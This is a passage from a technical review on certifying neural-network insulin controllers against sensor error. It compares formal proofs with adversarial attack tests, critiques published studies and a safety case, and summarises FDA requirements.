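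The 17,640 runs in *KnowSafe* do not provide such a limit, because they covered a grid of chosen faults instead of independent random draws, and thousands of them failed. The rule doesn't apply to a guided search either, because each run depends on earlier ones.

The limit holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. If the test draws sensor errors independently and real errors last for hours, a failure rate of 0.017% in the test does not apply to patients. The limit also doesn't bound the worst case. Suppose a controller fails only when all twelve errors in the hour after dinner are above +10 mg/dL. With independent errors spread evenly between −20 and +20 mg/dL, it would take about 50 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure, whereas a single run with a constant error of +20 mg/dL would trigger it.

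Before trusting a pass, a certifier can check the search for attacks by planting a known weakness in a copy of the controller, such as making it overdose the patient after an hour of high readings. If the search misses that weakness, finding nothing in the real controller is very weak evidence that it is safe.

### Patients, adaptive errors and sensor lag

Running more simulations per patient does not make up for testing few patients. If 5% of patients are vulnerable, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. By the same calculation as before, 20 patients without a failure give an upper limit of about 14% on the share of vulnerable patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, most policies performed clearly worse on patients they had not trained on, so a test that reuses the training patients is likely to be too favorable.

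A test can also miss failures if its sensor errors don't change in response to the patient. The faults in *KnowSafe* have a fixed start, duration and size. In a simulator with known meals and no randomness, this need not matter, because even an adaptive adversary produces a single sequence of errors, which a thorough search over fixed sequences could also find. When meals or noise vary from run to run, a fixed sequence can't be timed to the moment in each run when an error would do the most harm. Attacks found on an old version of the controller are likewise not adapted to a guard or detector added later, so the search has to run again with the new part in the loop. A test limited to errors that escape a detector, like those Tosun and colleagues studied, also needs that detector in the loop.

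Sensor lag is easy to leave out because it is part of the simulator rather than the search. Without lag in the simulator, random errors will rarely reproduce the way sensors read too high when glucose is falling. A tester who includes lag has to state whether the error bound covers it. Cameron and colleagues added up to 20 mg/dL to the simulated sensor's output instead of to blood glucose. Lag makes the Enlite sensor read 19 mg/dL too high when glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute. If the simulated output already included that error, the total could reach 39 mg/dL, almost twice the stated bound.

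## Comparing proofs with attack tests and judging the evidence

Suppose a proof shows that a controller is safe with every sensor error of up to 8 mg/dL, and an attack test makes the same controller unsafe using errors of up to 30 mg/dL. The proof also holds for every smaller bound, because the larger set of errors contains the smaller ones. For the same reason, the attack also works for every larger bound. The largest bound at which the controller is safe therefore lies between 8 and 30 mg/dL, but these two results don't show where.

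This reasoning holds only if the proof and the attack use the same patients, meals, starting states, time horizon and form of error. If an attack succeeded with a sensor error of 6 mg/dL, below the proved bound of 8 mg/dL, either the proof would contain a mistake or the two would differ in their assumptions, for example because the attack used a more detailed simulator. Replaying the attack on the proof's patient model should show which explanation is right.

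### A gap with a known answer

The invented loop from earlier, in which the controller corrects half of what it reads, one half-hour step late, is simple enough that we can calculate the real limit. The target is 110 mg/dL and the floor is 70, so glucose may fall by at most 40. The calculation covers three hours, or six steps, with glucose starting at the target and no meals.

Suppose a verifier bounds the correction and the patient's response separately. If b is the error bound and D(k) the computed limit on the deviation at step k, then

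D(k+1) = D(k) + 0.5·(D(k−1) + b).

After six steps, the proof's bound on the drop in glucose is 6b, so the proof holds for errors of up to 40/6 = 6.7 mg/dL. A tester who tries only constant errors can lower glucose by at most 1.25b, so the attack needs an error above 32 mg/dL to succeed. The true worst case over six steps is a drop of 1.5b, so the real limit is 26.7 mg/dL.

| Error bound (mg/dL) | Real situation | What the proof and attack establish |
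|---|---|---|
| Up to 6.7 | Safe | Safe |
| 6.7 to 26.7 | Safe | Nothing |
| 26.7 to 32 | Unsafe | Nothing |
| Above 32 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

About four fifths of this gap comes from the loose proof and the rest from the weak attack. Substituting the dose formula into the patient's equation would raise the proved bound to 26.7, and searching over errors that change sign would lower the attack's result to the same value.

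### Telling a loose proof from a weak attack

The exact limit for a real network is unknown, but a certifier can still find out whether the proof or the attack test needs improvement, for example by shortening the horizon until an exact calculation is possible. In the loop above, the separate bounds are exact after two steps and four times too wide after six. If the bounds in a real proof follow the same pattern, they are probably too loose over long horizons.

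Another way is to replay the case in which the proof fails. Some methods report the error sequence that breaks their bound, and the certifier can run that sequence in the simulator with the actual network. If glucose falls below the floor, the danger is real and the attack search missed it. If glucose never goes below 95, that sequence is a false alarm, although another could still be dangerous.

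The attack search should also be tested on a case where the answer is known. For a controller that holds its readings at 110 mg/dL, a constant sensor error above 40 mg/dL is known to be unsafe, so a search over long runs that finds no failure at an error of 45 mg/dL is too weak to trust.

Giving both the proof and the attack search more computing time also helps. If splitting the sets into smaller pieces raises the proved bound from 8 to 15, while several different search methods find no failure below 30, the original proof was loose. If neither number changes, the certificate covers only errors up to the lower one.

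### An exact search gives both answers

For a small network, the same program can either find an attack or prove that none exists within stated limits. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) encodes an insulin network as a mixed-integer program with an extra variable for the change in each input. The solver searches for changes within the limits that move the output into a chosen range. Any solution is an attack, and if the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, no such attack exists within those limits. A timeout leaves the question open, which happened with some larger networks for aircraft.

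The insulin network has 74 inputs, made up of 37 glucose values and 37 insulin values. In the targeted tests, the researchers took a single history with an output of 204 and tried to raise the output into three higher ranges, changing inputs by at most 5:

| Inputs changed at once | Output of 210 to 215 | Output of 215 to 220 | Output of 220 to 221 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 of 74 tries | 0 of 74 | 0 of 74 |
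| Two | 13 of 2,701 | 0 of 2,701 | 0 of 2,701 |
| All 74 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The zeros amount to proofs, and they cover more than the ranges in the table. The output of a ReLU network has no jumps, so it could not rise above 221 without passing through 210 to 215. So for this history, no allowed change to a single input can raise the output to 210 or more.

The researchers also ran what they call random attacks on 201 histories. In these attacks, the solver still optimized the changes, but the output only had to rise by a minimum amount. Changing one input by up to 20 raised the output by at least 10 in 293 of 14,874 tries, or 2%. Changing all 74 inputs by up to 5 raised it by at least 20 in every history. The second result is more relevant to a certificate because a calibration error affects every reading.

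Kashyap and colleagues' method could find the exact error size at which attacks become possible, though they did not look for it. If no attack exists at 1 mg/dL and one exists at 5, six more solves, each halving the interval, would narrow it to less than 0.1 mg/dL. Each solve on this network took about a tenth of a second or less. The answer would be exact for one output and one history, but it would not bound the patient's glucose.

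### A forecast mistaken for a dose

Kashyap and colleagues describe the output as an insulin dose, but their numbers don't fit. They report blood glucose readings from 0 to 0.3 mg/dL, which are too low to survive, and insulin values from 100 to 300. They give the "correct dose" as 204 and measure an overdose in mg/dL, a unit of concentration.

The numbers make sense if the glucose and insulin labels are swapped. Glucose then ranges from 100 to 300 mg/dL, each five-minute insulin dose ranges from 0 to 0.3 units, and the output is a glucose level of 204 mg/dL. This also matches the system that the attack paper says it attacked, the 2018 controller by Dutta and colleagues. That controller's networks forecast glucose from three hours of readings and doses, or 37 of each at five-minute intervals, and a separate optimizer chooses the dose. The two extra networks that the attack paper describes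 as alarms for unsafe doses are the controller's quantile forecasts.

The study therefore appears to have attacked a forecast. Moving a forecast from 204 to 210 mg/dL is a small change, since the 2018 networks were typically off by about 7 mg/dL. The paper warns that repeated attacks could add up to a lethal overdose, but its tests did not include the optimizer or a patient. In the 2018 simulations with clinical patients, the optimizer could give no more than 7 units of insulin in three and a half hours. That cap limits the harm from repeated attacks, although 7 units could still be dangerous for someone who hasn't eaten.

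The swap also affects the all-input result. The limit of 5 probably applied to the glucose readings, while each insulin value could take any value between 0 and 0.3 units. A faulty sensor can't change the pump's record of past doses, so a test for a sensor-error certificate should keep those values fixed. The attack might then succeed less often, because it could change fewer inputs.

Other details conflict too. The text gives 50 neurons per hidden layer, but a table gives 8, as in the 2018 networks. The introduction reports about 7,000 successful attacks on the insulin network and the results section reports 5,500, while the summary table's counts total 5,491. That table also includes 74 single-input tries, 49 of them successful, that the detailed results omit. They probably belong to the range from 204 to 210, which appears only in the all-input results. If so, many single inputs can raise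 the output slightly, but none can raise it by 6 or more.

### Proof and attack compared

| | Proof | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| What a success covers | Every error, patient and meal in the stated sets, up to the horizon | The runs that the search tried |
| Dependence on the patient model | Needs equations simple enough to analyze, and holds only for patients who follow them | Needs only a simulator, which can be more detailed, but a failure it finds may not occur in a real patient |
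| Cost | Under a second for some single outputs, minutes to hours for a loop, and exponential growth at worst | Little for each run, but with no natural point at which to stop |
| Network size | At most 12 inputs and 1,000 neurons in the 2026 competition for loops; much larger for a single output | Any size |
| What a failure tells the designer | The danger may be real, or the bounds may be too loose | A specific sequence of errors causes harm, and anyone can replay it |

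Attack tests take less effort than proofs, so it makes sense to run them and fix the failures they find before attempting a proof. They are also useful after a proof succeeds. If the proof uses a three-equation patient model, attacks on a more detailed simulator can check whether the simpler model left out a danger.

For RL4BG, the available evidence about sensor error still consists of simulations and attacks like those of Chang and colleagues.

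### How the evidence enters a safety case

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) develops one for an insulin system in which a network forecasts glucose and a control algorithm chooses the dose.

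The researchers divide the main claim in two. The network's forecasts must be accurate, and the control algorithm must dose safely if they are. The paper covers only the claim about the network in detail. The researchers assume that the sensor is safe and that experts have examined the requirements for the control algorithm, including the one a patient cares about most, that glucose always stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Another requirement, as printed, has the controller give additional insulin while glucose is below target, presumably because a "not" is missing.

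The network takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data and forecasts the next 30 minutes. It has layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons. Bagheri and colleagues trained it on data from 20 virtual patients over 40 days, after removing ten others whose simulated glucose had gone negative. On test data its root-mean-square error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the required 12.

The researchers then used a network verifier to check physiological properties, such as whether insulin lowers the forecast and a meal raises it. They began with the full range of values in the data and thresholds from the medical literature, and the network violated every property. They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error, and repeated the checks on a larger network with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers. Some of the results are below. (The paper gives no units for insulin or meals.)

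| Property of the forecast (mg/dL) | Range of the past hour's readings | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes by at most 20 per step | 109 to 180 | Proved | Proved after 16 days |
| At most 230 after an insulin input of 5 | 211 to 220 | Proved | Proved |
| Below 220 after an insulin input of 5 | 212 to 222 | Proved | Violated |
| Above 200 after a meal input of 20 | Exactly 180 | Proved | Proved |
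| Above 200 after a meal input of 20 | 180 to 183 | Violated | Proved |

The last two rows are the most relevant to sensor error. For the small network, the property no longer held when the readings could vary by just 3 mg/dL. The network's low average error on test data did not reveal this failure.

The proofs in the table are weak evidence of safety. The researchers adjusted the properties until some of them held, so the results show where the network behaves well, but not that it meets a requirement set in advance. Some properties are also easy to meet. If readings are at most 220, even a network that ignored insulin could forecast at most 230 after a dose, so meeting that limit doesn't show that insulin lowers the forecast. The paired check that Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton used tests the effect of insulin directly.

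The training data have gaps as well. Only 0.11% of samples showed low glucose and 0.14% showed high glucose, and the simulator included no exercise, no elderly patients and nobody over 118 kg. Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but still count their requirement for patients with frequent low and high glucose as met.

This safety case lacks evidence it would need to cover bounded sensor error. It would need sensor data showing how often real errors stay within the error set, patient data showing that real patients respond like those in the model, and tests confirming that the pump runs the network the verifier checked. The proof uses these claims to reach a conclusion about true glucose, but it can't establish any of them.

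### What US regulators ask for

In the US, 21 CFR 862.1356 regulates software that automatically calculates insulin doses and commands a pump. The FDA published the rule in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) as a result of Tandem's application for Control-IQ. The rule requires clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use, but it does not mention mathematical proof. The FDA can also require a manufacturer to collect data on rare adverse events after launch.

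Several parts of the rule could make use of a proof or an attack test:

- The manufacturer has to specify how well a connected glucose sensor must perform and how it will ensure that sensors meet the specification. An error set could form part of this specification.
- The manufacturer has to show that it has adequately controlled every hazard and validated every control in the final design. A proof about a dose limit could support this.
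- Treatment has to stay safe when communication fails or resumes. A proof that includes missing readings would be relevant here.
- The controller has to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds.

The last requirement doesn't cover every sensor error, because a reading of 150 mg/dL is within any sensible bounds even when true glucose is 110. The rule also restricts controllers to cleared glucose sensors unless the FDA accepts an alternative, but clearance doesn't guarantee a maximum error.

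Nazzal, Alalfi and Cordy write in *A Survey on the Verification and Validation of Artificial Pancreas Software Systems* that certification of medical devices relies heavily on clinical trials. Their search for papers on artificial pancreas security returned 20, only one of which used formal methods for validation. Trials test devices on real patients, which no proof can do, but they are too small to rule out rare failures. If none of 350 participants had severe hypoglycemia, the true rate over the same period could still be almost 1%.

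The FDA also has nonbinding guidance on what to submit for devices that use AI. The main document is a draft from January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

In the draft, the FDA uses "validation" to mean objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use, not the tuning that AI developers often call validation. Manufacturers should assess risks in both normal and fault conditions. For an insulin controller, fault conditions would include a faulty sensor. Manufacturers should also report performance with confidence intervals, break it down by important patient groups, and describe the device's known limitations. Those limitations could include a certificate's error bound and patient ranges.

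Attack tests clearly fit the draft's cybersecurity section. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists model evasion, such as crafting inputs to deceive a model, among the threats it covers. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that the law firm has seen a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, but its examples concern data management, data poisoning and personal data, not false sensor readings.

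A proof about one set of weights does not apply to a retrained network. Under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can get a plan for specified changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new submission. The plan could require each retrained version to pass the same verification before release, with the property and error set unchanged. A proof that covers only a guard would not need repeating after retraining.

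### Questions for any claim of certification

1. Does the claim concern true glucose, or only a reading, a forecast or a dose? Do the units and ranges fit that description?
2. Which error sequences does it cover, and what share of real sensors stay within them for their whole lifetime?
3. Which patients, meals, exercise and starting states does it cover?
4. Does the time horizon include the full effect of the last dose that a sensor error could have changed?
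5. Did the researchers fix the property and its thresholds before they ran the verifier?
6. Did the tool return a proof, or did it time out or merely find no counterexample? Has a second tool confirmed the result?
7. Does the proof include everything between the sensor and the pump, such as filters, guards, alarms and the response to missing readings?
8. What is the smallest error at which an attack succeeds, and did the attack use the same assumptions as the proof?
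9. Would a useless controller, such as one that never gives insulin, also pass?
10. Does the device run exactly the network that the verifier checked, and who repeats the proof after an update?
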